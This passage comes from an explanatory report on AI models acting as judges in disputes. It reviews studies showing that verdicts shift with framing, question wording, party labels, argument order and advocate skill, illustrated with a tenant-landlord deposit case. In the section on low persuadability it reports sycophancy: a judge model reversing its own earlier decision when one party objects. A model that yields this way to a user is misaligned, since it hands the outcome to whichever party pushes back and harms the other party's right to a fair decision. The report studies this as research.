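The layout could have helped him, because the model may have added headings and lists. The wording could have helped too, since judge models have preferred AI-written descriptions even when the facts were the same. Each effect has appeared in controlled tests, but not in tests with opposing submissions. The effects may also overlap, since an AI-written product description could have won partly because of its layout or length.

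The landlord's use of the judge's own model probably matters less. Larger models showed some self-preference on exam questions in the stand-in test, but in Żatuchin's analysis the effect was at most a few points when the alternative was human writing. On this evidence, the landlord would have gained almost as much from a different model that wrote equally well.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the effects might combine. Suppose that the tenant has the stronger case and would win 75% of the time if both parties had written unaided. Suppose also that, when the cases are equally strong, the judge model finds for the party with the AI-written submission 65% of the time. Under the logistic model used earlier for the effect of order, the tenant's chance falls to

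1 / (1 + e^−(1.10 − 0.62)) = 62%

where 1.10 and 0.62 are the log-odds of 75% and 65%. If the landlord's use of the judge's own model raises the 65% to 67%, the tenant's chance falls further, to 60%. AI drafting in general would cost her about 13 points and the choice of model about 2.

The figure for disputes could be lower than 65%, because two submissions contain different facts and evidence, whereas two descriptions of the same product differ mainly in their writing. The figure could also be higher, because the drafting model has more room to add structure and detail to a submission than to a product description.

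The drafting model may also choose arguments that the judge model finds convincing. If the landlord asks it whether stained carpet counts as ordinary wear, it may build the submission around its own reading of the lease, and the judge model may agree because it would have read the lease the same way. The study by Tan and colleagues makes this plausible, but no one has tested it with legal submissions. The effect would be hard to see in the verdict because the judge model would explain its decision by referring to the lease, not the writing.

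Some of the landlord's advantage may be legitimate. If the drafting model finds a clause he had overlooked that supports his case, his submission is stronger on the merits. The tenant could reduce her disadvantage by using a model too, but a party with a weaker model might still be worse off, since GPT-4's descriptions did much better than GPT-3.5's in the product test.

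## Does the way the facts are told, or the question put, change the verdict?

It often does. In the largest test on everyday conflicts, judge models changed about a quarter of their verdicts when researchers rewrote the narration and adjusted the question to match. Small edits to the story had little effect. The evidence is stronger for the question's wording, which a tribunal controls, than for the wording of a party's account, because rewriting an account usually changes some of what it conveys.

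### The same fact in two sentences

A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by wording or point of view while the underlying facts stay the same. Suppose a landlord and a tenant agree about what happened to the contents of a furnished flat. Either of these sentences would report it:

- The tenant returned all 20 items on the inventory, 18 of them undamaged.
- The tenant returned all 20 items on the inventory, 2 of them damaged.

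The two sentences are logically equivalent, so if a judge model reliably rules for the tenant after reading the first and for the landlord after reading the second, the difference in wording changed the verdict.

If the landlord adds that the tenant also damaged furniture in her last flat, he has made a new claim, and the model has to decide whether it is relevant and whether to believe it. Changing the verdict in response might be right or wrong, but it isn't a framing effect.

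Much real rewording falls between these two cases. "The tenant moved out on 3 May" and "the tenant abandoned the flat on 3 May" give the same date, but the second also suggests that she left without notice. Framing experiments therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers kept the facts fixed.

### Everyday conflicts in twelve versions

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B each judge 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". People on the forum describe a conflict, for instance with a partner or a flatmate, and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

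A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote 11 altered versions of each post:

- Surface edits (three versions) removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant remark, for example about the weather.
- Persuasion cues (six versions) added a sentence meant to shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "They've done this kind of thing before".
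- Changes of point of view (two versions) retold the post without the forum's slang, once in the first person and once in the third, with the narrator as "the main person".

This produced about 129,000 judgments. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the original post. The last column shows how often three runs on the original post did not all give the same verdict.

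| Judge model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Three identical runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

On average, surface edits changed no more verdicts than the last column would suggest, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat their effect as noise. But that column is a slightly high baseline for a single new run, because it measures disagreement among three runs. If each run has a 2% chance of departing from the model's usual verdict on a post, three runs will disagree about 6% of the time. Surface edits may therefore have had a small effect, most plausibly on GPT-4.1. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. About 38% of the posts kept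 their verdicts under every surface edit but not under a change of point of view.

Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 of them and the other in 8.

### How much of the effect comes from the narrator?

Who tells the story seems to matter less than the figure of 24.3% suggests. That figure combines two versions. The first-person version changed 21.3% of verdicts, although the same person was still describing the same events. The third-person version, which replaced the narrator's voice with a neutral one, changed 27.3%, so the change of voice seems to have added only about 6 percentage points.

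Most of the effect must have another cause, and the wording of the question is a likely one. For the original posts, the models chose between the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole". For the rewritten posts, the labels referred to being "at fault". The instructions defined the forum's labels in terms of fault and blame, but in ordinary speech a person can be at fault without being an asshole. The rewritten posts also dropped the slang and conventions of the forum, where most narrators are cleared. Because the labels and the narration changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

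If the effect came mainly from the narrator's voice, the model might treat a tenant who writes "I" differently from a landlord whose solicitor writes "the landlord" throughout. The wording of the tribunal's question would matter more if the effect came mainly from the labels. "Did the tenant behave unreasonably?" and "Is the tenant liable for the damage?" are different questions in law, though they may sound alike, and could properly have different answers.

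### Who gains, and which verdicts change most easily

The two changes of point of view altered 5,640 verdicts, or 24.3% of all judgments. In 1,852 of the altered verdicts, a narrator who had been cleared was now blamed, alone or with others, and in 1,254 a narrator who had been blamed was now cleared. The rest did not change whether the narrator carried any blame. On balance the changes favored the other party, but the net shift was only about 2.6% of all judgments.

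The changes also made verdicts against one person less common and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one more common. Verdicts that had held the narrator solely responsible were especially affected. They changed in 42.3% of cases when the point of view changed, but in only about 9% under surface edits or persuasion cues.

Across all the altered versions, verdicts that blamed no one changed most often (54.0%), followed by those that blamed everyone (50.6%), the narrator (29.8%) and the other party (8.9%). The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, which don't fit the reported overall average of 12.4%. More than half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and at these rates the average would be at least 18%. The ranking makes sense because a verdict of shared or no blame often reflects a close case. In a tenancy dispute, the equivalent might be a decision to divide the deposit.

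A post was more likely to get a different verdict after an edit if the model's answers to it varied between identical runs, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model.

Persuasion cues sometimes backfired. The three cues meant to help the narrator turned 1,404 verdicts against narrators and 938 in their favour. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Most of the models originally blamed no one. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". Across all posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. A sentence reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points.

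### Changing the instructions and leaving the story alone

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then changed how they asked for the verdict, using 100 unaltered posts. They compared the standard format, in which the models gave a verdict and then an explanation, with three alternatives.

| Judge model | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to the system message | No instructions or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
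| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The percentages are the share of verdicts that changed. The system message is a separate part of the prompt where developers usually put standing instructions. Moving the instructions there, with nearly the same wording, changed almost twice as many of GPT-4.1's verdicts as asking it to explain itself before giving a verdict.

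The paper concludes that the format of the question matters more than anything in the story, but that is clearly true only of the last column. The other two formats changed slightly fewer verdicts than the point-of-view versions, and the sample exaggerates their effect. The sample had equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts, so shared-blame and no-blame verdicts, which change easily, were more common than in the full collection.

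Some of the changed verdicts in the last column are probably sorting errors. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form replies, which another model sorted into the five verdicts. That model agreed with two human readers on only 48% and 56% of replies, but it agreed with them much more often on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

The answer format seems to affect whether the model treats a story as a dispute to judge or as a request for sympathy and practical advice. When the model was given a list of verdict labels, 38.2% of its replies blamed the narrator alone. Without the labels, only 9.2% did, and 21% gave no verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict had a smaller effect, and may have worked by making the model describe both people's conduct first. It blamed one person alone in 67.2% of cases, compared with 71.0% when the verdict came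 first and 78.8% when the instructions were in the system message.

Longer reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 69.2% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 67.8% with it off. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the standard V3.

### Labels for the parties

A tribunal also has to label the parties. Zheng and colleagues had already found that renaming two chatbots changed which answer Claude v1 preferred. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) tested labels on debates between people from the website debate.org, treating the audience's vote as the correct result. They labelled the side for the motion (Pro) and the side against it (Con) as A and B, P and C, 1 and −1, or Pro and Con.

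In a set of debates where each side had won half, GPT-3.5 named Con the winner in about 50% to 54% of debates with three of the four pairs of labels, but in 76% when the labels were 1 and −1. The arguments were the same, so calling Con "−1" apparently gave it a large advantage. But GPT-4 was most accurate with 1 and −1 (86.2%) and least accurate with Pro and Con (79.7%).

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to name the loser instead of the winner. With two sides and no ties, the questions are equivalent, but GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 37.7%. It would score about this low if, in roughly seven debates out of ten, it overlooked the word "loser" and named the side it thought had won. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 80.9%.

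Both models are long out of date, and these errors may have disappeared. The test is still easy to repeat with "claimant" and "respondent", but unlike A and B, those labels have a legal meaning: they indicate who brought the case and perhaps who has to prove it. If the verdict changes when "Party A" becomes "claimant", the model may therefore be correctly applying the burden of proof. That could not justify a change when "Party A" becomes "Party 1".

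### Negated questions

A tribunal could ask a judge model whether it agrees that the landlord should keep the deposit, or whether it agrees that the landlord should not keep it. A consistent model that agrees with one statement will disagree with the other.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, varying the wording of the question. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a shop. One version asked the models to agree or disagree that "he should rob the store", and another that "he should not rob the store". Two more complicated versions also mentioned the goal, as in "he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". Each model answered each version 30 times.

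To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the action.

| Group of models | Support when asked "should" | Support when asked "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |

The small models disagreed with both statements about three quarters of the time. In the deposit case, such a model would usually reject both "the landlord should keep the deposit" and "the landlord should not keep the deposit", so its verdict would favour the tenant if it were given the first statement and the landlord if it were given the second.

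Support also shifted more on some single dilemmas than it did on average. The US models' measured support for the robbery rose from 40% to 98% when "not" was added. On the two legal dilemmas, out of 14 in total, the gap between a model's highest and lowest support across all four versions averaged 45 percentage points. The gap averaged 36 points in medicine and 65 in finance, but with two dilemmas per field, the differences between fields are only suggestive.

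Averaged over all the dilemmas, the same gap was 18 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Grok 4.1, it was 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it. These averages include the complicated versions, which change more than the word "not", so they overstate sensitivity to negation alone. Randomness between runs does not seem to be the cause, because removing it in a subset of models did not shrink the gap.

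Two annotators read 198 responses, including the reasoning, and found a much smaller effect than the simple count did. Of 102 responses that the simple count treated as support, 39 did not support the action, mostly because the reasoning opposed it. After adjustment for how the sample was drawn, the annotators' measure of support was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". Some of the apparent reversals therefore came from models that reasoned sensibly but selected the wrong answer. The verdict contradicted the explanation in 13% of the responses.

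The mismatch between verdict and reasoning suggests that a person who reads the explanation could catch some of these errors, but that wouldn't help the losing party if the tribunal acted only on the verdict. The models had to give the verdict before the reasoning, which may have made the mismatch more common.

The test also has a logical gap, because someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required could consistently disagree with both statements. The annotators found only one such response in 198, so this can hardly explain the results. The gap could matter more in a dispute, where a landlord, for example, may be entitled to keep a deposit without being obliged to.

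### Questions that assume an answer

A question can also suggest its own answer, as "Is this a claim for unpaid rent?" does by naming only one possibility. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on such questions. Of the 294 legal items, 200 required the model to identify the legal issue in a person's account of a problem, and 94 required it to decide whether a piece of evidence was hearsay.

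In one item, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name as the defendant. Legal experts classified this as a question about courts, not consumer law. The researchers then worded the question about the same account in many ways, such as "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" and "Is this a consumer question?". Some versions also quoted a passage from the account that pointed towards the right or wrong answer.

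Across law, medicine and finance combined, accuracy with multiple-choice answers was 55% to 62% for a neutral question, 70% to 90% when the question favoured the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. Helpful suggestions raised accuracy more than misleading ones lowered it, but the 48% to 62% range averages over different types of misleading question. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 61% when the question itself named the wrong answer, and from 67% to 85% when the question was neutral and only cited a misleading reason. The second range is higher than accuracy with no reason at all, so those reasons may not have been very misleading.

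Kim and colleagues stress a stricter measure, which credits a model for an item only if it answers every version correctly. By this measure, all nine models scored 0.0% on yes-or-no questions. But each item had about 63 yes-or-no versions, so even a model that was right 95% of the time would rarely answer them all correctly if its errors were independent. The average accuracy is more worrying, at only 52% to 61% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

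Most of these models did better when the correct answer was "yes", which suggests a tendency to agree with the question, but the small models in the negation test tended to disagree. A question that states the claim might therefore help the claimant with one model and hurt the claimant with another. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence about recent models that reason at length before deciding.

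### Emotional statements by defendants

Parties also appeal to emotion. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduced JuryBench, a set of 500 invented and deliberately controversial criminal cases, written by GPT-5.4 and reviewed by a practising lawyer. Twenty models played jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and decided each case with and without a statement by the defendant, making about 432,000 decisions in all. The statements were about 15 sentences long and combined excuses, remorse and appeals for sympathy. An expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

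| Judge model | Milder verdict after the statement | Harsher verdict after the statement | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | −0.55 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.1% | 9.1% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 7.0% | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | +0.39 |
| Qwen 3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | +0.59 |

The statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. When verdicts changed, 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. The average changes were small on a 15-point scale, and some of the changed verdicts would probably have differed between identical runs anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost equal numbers of milder and harsher verdicts, so the statements may have had no consistent effect on it.

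The simulated jurors' explanations show how a defendant's statement could backfire. One juror played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 acquitted when given no statement but convicted when given one, explaining that its inconsistencies weakened the defendant's credibility. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 also switched from acquittal to conviction, and wrote that a charismatic speech did not outweigh the financial evidence and the defendant's "own admission". However, a statement changed the verdict of a juror played by Gemini 3 Flash from conviction to acquittal in the case of a woman who had concealed a murder weapon and said she wanted to protect her family from retaliation.

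Wu also tested which features of a statement mattered. The lawyer had scored each statement for emotional force and remorse. More emotional statements led to milder verdicts with slightly more than half of the models, but to harsher ones with some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse helped the defendant with DeepSeek V4 and the Gemini models, but counted against the defendant, more like a confession, with Grok and a few GPT models. The most consistent factor was whether the defendant's background was likely to appeal to a juror with the political views the researchers had assigned. This last result may not apply to a judge model that has been given no such role.

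These experiments do not isolate framing, because a statement adds claims and admissions as well as emotion. A tenant who writes that she is terribly sorry about the carpet may also be conceding that she stained it. If a judge model rules against her because of that concession, it is relying on evidence. It would be a framing effect if the verdict changed when she made the same concession in a flat tone.

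### Does the point of view carry real information?

Many of these changes are arguably reasonable. A narrator chooses what to disclose, so a story told by one party deserves some suspicion. "The landlord ignored my calls" is an allegation, while "The landlord ignored the tenant's calls", in a neutral summary, reads like an established fact. A person's comments on their own conduct may also reveal their attitude. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of point of view can subtly alter how responsible or deliberate someone's actions appear.

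This objection has some force, but it doesn't fit their results very well. If the models had distrusted the narrator's version, retelling it neutrally should have helped the narrator by making the selected events look established. Instead, the changes of point of view hurt narrators on balance. The objection also cannot explain why 21.3% of verdicts changed in the first-person version, where the narrator still told the story. It applies more strongly to the persuasion cues and to JuryBench, where the added sentences make new claims.

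Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, raise a similar objection to earlier work, including the Reddit study. To try to avoid the same problem, they told a model to preserve the facts when rewriting cases, then checked the rewrites for factual changes. Their cases include 6,725 based on US Supreme Court decisions, in which a model must rule for one of the two parties. They also measured how often an ordinary paraphrase changed the decision.

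Retelling the Supreme Court cases in terms of different values changed many more decisions than paraphrasing them did. Llama 3.1 8B changed 39.9% of its decisions after the retelling and 18.5% after a paraphrase. The corresponding rates were 41.5% and 25.0% for Mistral 7B, and 49.2% and 19.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Describing one outcome by its immediate effects and the other by its long-term effects raised the share of changed decisions only 3 to 7 percentage points above the share for a paraphrase. More vivid wording changed about as many decisions as a paraphrase, or fewer.

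The researchers directed each value-laden retelling towards the side the model had not chosen, so the high figures show how much one-sided wording can help the losing party, not how often verdicts would change if both parties used it. The retellings may also have altered the facts slightly. In one example from another part of the test, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which omits the claim that the ideology is harmful. The three models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, although Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and commercial ones.

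The objection applies least to experiments that leave the story unchanged. Moving the instructions, replacing A and B with 1 and −1, asking for the loser, and adding "not" to the question each changed verdicts, though none gave the model new information about what happened. The objection also has little force against surface edits, but those had little effect.

The best-supported framing effects therefore come from the person who sets the question, not from the parties. This is partly because researchers can vary a question more easily than a party's account without changing the facts. Even so, a tribunal could treat both submissions carefully and still influence the result by how it words the issue. If it takes its wording from the landlord's claim form, the landlord gains that influence, which is one argument for having someone neutral restate the issues first.

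Researchers could test the parties' own wording more precisely with pairs like the two inventory sentences. They could write each agreed fact in two logically equivalent forms, one more favorable to each side, and give the judge model every combination several times. If the landlord won more often when his submission used the forms more favorable to him, neither new information nor a change of narrator could explain it.

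## What happens when the two texts are opposing legal arguments?

The order of the arguments still affects the verdict, and so does the skill of the advocates. In the main study of this question, swapping two opposing legal arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model, and a strong advocate beat a weak one in 63% to just over 90%. Some of the reversals would probably have happened without the swap. Some of the strong advocate's advantage may be deserved, because a better argument ought to win more often.

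### Fifteen appeals that divided the courts

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) wanted legal questions without an obvious answer, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The US cases came from the collection Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built. OpenAI's o1 summarized each case in three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

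GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as advocates. Each model wrote five arguments for each side of every case from the facts alone, and another five after also reading what the real lawyers had argued. This produced 1,200 arguments, with a limit of 300 words each. No model saw the opposing argument that its own would be compared with.

Most of the 20 judges were models that appear twice with different reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, appears with a reasoning budget of about 8,000 tokens and again with about 1,000. Every judge received the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each party, always from two different advocates. It had to reason step by step, decide as a court in that country would, and name a winner. Suttle and Lillis discarded only 35 of 24,000 verdicts for not clearly naming a winner. They noticed that the named winner occasionally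 seemed to contradict the reasoning before it, but counted those verdicts as they stood.

This setup is much closer to a real dispute than a comparison of chatbot answers is, but it is still simpler than most. The judge starts from a neutral statement of facts. In a case about a tenant's stained carpet, the date of the stain would already be established, and only the legal consequence would be open. The arguments are also short, and neither side can reply to the other.

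### How much the advocate matters

A fair hearing requires a decision-maker who can be persuaded, since there is no point in hearing a party whose arguments could never change the result. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate is deciding on skill. Suttle and Lillis measure where a model stands between these extremes with a score they call persuadability. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the score is

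p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Advocates are assigned to parties at random, so differences in the strength of the cases should even out. The score is the stronger advocate's win rate minus 0.5, so it ranges from 0 if each advocate wins half the trials to 0.5 if one wins them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger reasoning budget, scored 0.233 in its most lopsided pairing, which corresponds to the stronger advocate winning 85 of 116 trials, or 73%.

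Across the 20 judges, the score for the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, ranged from 0.131 to 0.405. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, and DeepSeek's standard chat model had the highest. Averaged over all six pairings of advocates, scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time.

The lower scores are less impressive than they look because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead. A judge that tossed a coin would score above zero whenever luck gave one advocate more wins. With about 100 trials per pairing, its average score would be roughly 0.04, half the lowest average in the study. The significance tests account for luck, though, and every judge passed them. The scores also depend on the choice of advocates, and Suttle and Lillis picked these four because early trials suggested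 they differed in persuasiveness.

Self-preference does not seem to explain GPT-5.1's success as an advocate. As judges, the DeepSeek models gave it a bigger advantage over GPT-4o than GPT-5.1 itself did.

### Swapping the parties

To test for order effects, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties in the opposite order. They chose this pairing because the gap between the advocates was widest, so order should matter least there.

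The reversal rate ranged from 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had replaced the withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, to 57.8% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. The study also gives each judge's first-place share. The reversal rate is u + v and the first-place share is 1/2 + (u − v)/2, so the two figures determine how the reversals split between u and v. The last two columns of the table show this split, which the study does not report.

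| Judge model | Winner changed | First-place share | First-placed party won both times | Second-placed party won both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger budget) | 11.2% | 51.3% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17.2% | 50.9% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger budget) | 18.1% | 43.5% | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (no reasoning) | 23.3% | 40.9% | 2.6% | 20.7% |
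| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 24.1% | 56.9% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 57.8% | 51.3% | 30.2% | 27.6% |

GPT-5-nano changed its verdict more than half the time, yet its first-place share was the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Mistral Small changed its verdict less often, but more than nine in ten of its reversals favoured the second party. A tenant would have good reason to want second place if Mistral Small judged her case. She would have no reason to prefer either place with GPT-5-nano, although the order would probably decide her case.

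Suttle and Lillis report a significant lean in eight judges, three towards the first party and five towards the second. One of the eight is Gemini, but its first-party share of 51.3% is well within chance by their own figures, so their results support only seven.

The study's test probably misses others because it treats every verdict as an independent coin toss. When the same party wins in both orders, it wins once from first place and once from second, so only the reversals can reveal a lean. The published percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger budget, imply 21 reversals, 18 towards the second party and 3 towards the first. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 600 attempts, but the study's test gives a probability of 5.7%, so the study reports the lean as insignificant. If only reversals are counted, about 12 of the 20 judges had a significant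 lean. Neither test is exact, because the trials reuse the same 15 cases.

The direction again depended on the model. The Claude and Mistral models and Qwen 3 32B leaned towards the second party, while Qwen 3 8B and DeepSeek's reasoning model leaned towards the first. The swap also reversed the names in the closing question ("party 1 or party 2"), so these results can't show whether the models responded to the order of the arguments or to the order of the names.

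On average, the order of the arguments mattered less than which model argued the case. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, appearing second instead of first raised a party's chance of winning by about 13 percentage points, while having GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o as advocate raised it by about 47. With Mistral Small as judge, the increases were roughly 29 and 43 points.

### Would the verdict have changed anyway?

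To check how many reversals were just variation between runs, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases repeatedly from the facts and the legal issue, without arguments, and recorded how often it gave its usual answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. Suttle and Lillis conclude that for almost every judge, the swap changed far more verdicts than this variation would.

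That conclusion is too strong for some judges, because two runs can disagree when either of them departs from the usual answer. By the formula given earlier, they do so with probability 2c(1 − c), where c is how often the model gives its usual answer to a case. The study reports only the average of c over all the cases, which leaves a range:

1 − c ≤ average disagreement between two runs ≤ 2c(1 − c)

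When c averages 92%, the upper limit of about 15% applies if every case is equally unstable. The lower limit of 8% applies if the model picks each side half the time in 16% of cases and always gives the same answer in the rest.

The ranges in the next table are again a calculation from the published figures, not a result of the study.

| Judge model | Usual answer without arguments | Expected disagreement between identical runs | Winner changed after the swap |
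|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger budget) | 92% | 8% to 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (low reasoning) | 89% | 11% to 20% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 93% | 7% to 13% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger budget) | 97% | 3% to 6% | 18% |
| Qwen 3 32B (reasoning) | 94% | 6% to 11% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88% | 12% to 21% | 35% |
| Magistral Small | 71% | 29% to 41% | 38% |

Random variation could account for all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals but only a third or less of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Five of the 20 judges have reversal rates within the range that random variation could produce. One of them is Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, but its reversals favoured the second party by about three to one, so order must have affected its verdicts too.

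The control's prompts contained no arguments, and no calculation can correct for that. Two competent arguments for opposite results might make a model's answers vary more than the bare facts do, or less. Repeating the full prompt unchanged would have avoided this problem and taken no more computation than the swap.

### When low persuadability means chance

A judge can score low on persuadability because it forms its own view of the law and holds to it regardless of who argues, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one and decides more or less at random. Either way, each advocate wins about half the time.

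To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis ran trials with only one side represented. The judge first ruled on the bare facts, then was given GPT-5.1's argument for the party it had ruled against. One version presented the argument in a fresh prompt, while the other also included the judge's earlier decision, as in a continuing conversation.

| Judge model | Average persuadability, both sides arguing | Changed its decision, fresh prompt | Changed its decision, earlier decision shown |
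|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro (larger budget) | 0.110 | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger budget) | 0.103 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 0.108 | 17% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.117 | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 0.089 | 82% | 77% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 86% | 92% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 0.185 | 76% | 59% |

The persuadability scores in the first column come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the real lawyers' arguments. In the Gemini row, the first column is for version 3 and the other columns are for version 3.1.

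The first six judges look almost the same when both parties argue, but very different when only one does. The three small models changed their decision in at least three quarters of the fresh prompts. Because they were easy to persuade, their low scores with two advocates probably mean that they couldn't distinguish the better argument from the worse one. The three large models rarely changed theirs, which suggests that they had assessed the case itself.

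A second comparison suggests the same conclusion. A judge with its own view of a case should tend to favour the same party, whoever argues for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger budget, had a statistically significant preference for one party in 80% or more of the 15 cases, while GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one in about half.

A model can also be too resistant to argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision after 7% of the one-sided arguments, but it departed from its usual answer about as often when it was given no arguments. The arguments may have had no effect. Perhaps its usual answer already reflected the points they made, but a party would want to know that its submission could affect the decision.

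Claude Sonnet 4.5's jump from 11% to 55% is odd, since people usually defend a decision they have already announced. The rate rose by 31 to 59 percentage points across all four Claude configurations. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user that training for helpfulness can produce. If a tribunal showed the landlord a draft decision and passed only his objections back to the model, he might well get it reversed just by objecting. The figures for the small models raise a similar concern about cases where the other party never replies.

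### Better law or better prose?

A judge that can be persuaded is not necessarily biased by presentation. The judge is responding to the merits if GPT-5.1 wins because it finds a relevant statute that GPT-4o overlooked, but not if it wins because its sentences sound more authoritative. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these explanations in several ways, and their results slightly favour content but do not settle the question.

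The main method was to give the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If a weak advocate loses because it misses good points, the summary should help it catch up. Persuadability fell slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but the drop was not significant for any of them.

They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself before four judges, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, taking between 51% and 68% of the wins, though only one of the eight results was significant by itself. GPT-4o gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1 did, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had been missing legal points, but the effect is much too small to explain GPT-4o's heavy defeats.

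The comparison between countries is harder to interpret. Judge models presumably know more US law than Irish law, so if they respond to legal content, they should distinguish good arguments from bad ones more reliably in US cases. Persuadability was indeed lower for Irish cases than for US ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the differences among the three jurisdictions were significant in only 13. There were only five cases from each country, and the Irish ones may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer points for the advocates to find.

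Two law graduates provided a human standard. They read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written by two different models for the same party, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. The judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the judge models may respond to something the graduates did not value. However, the graduates are a weak standard for comparison because they agreed with each other so little.

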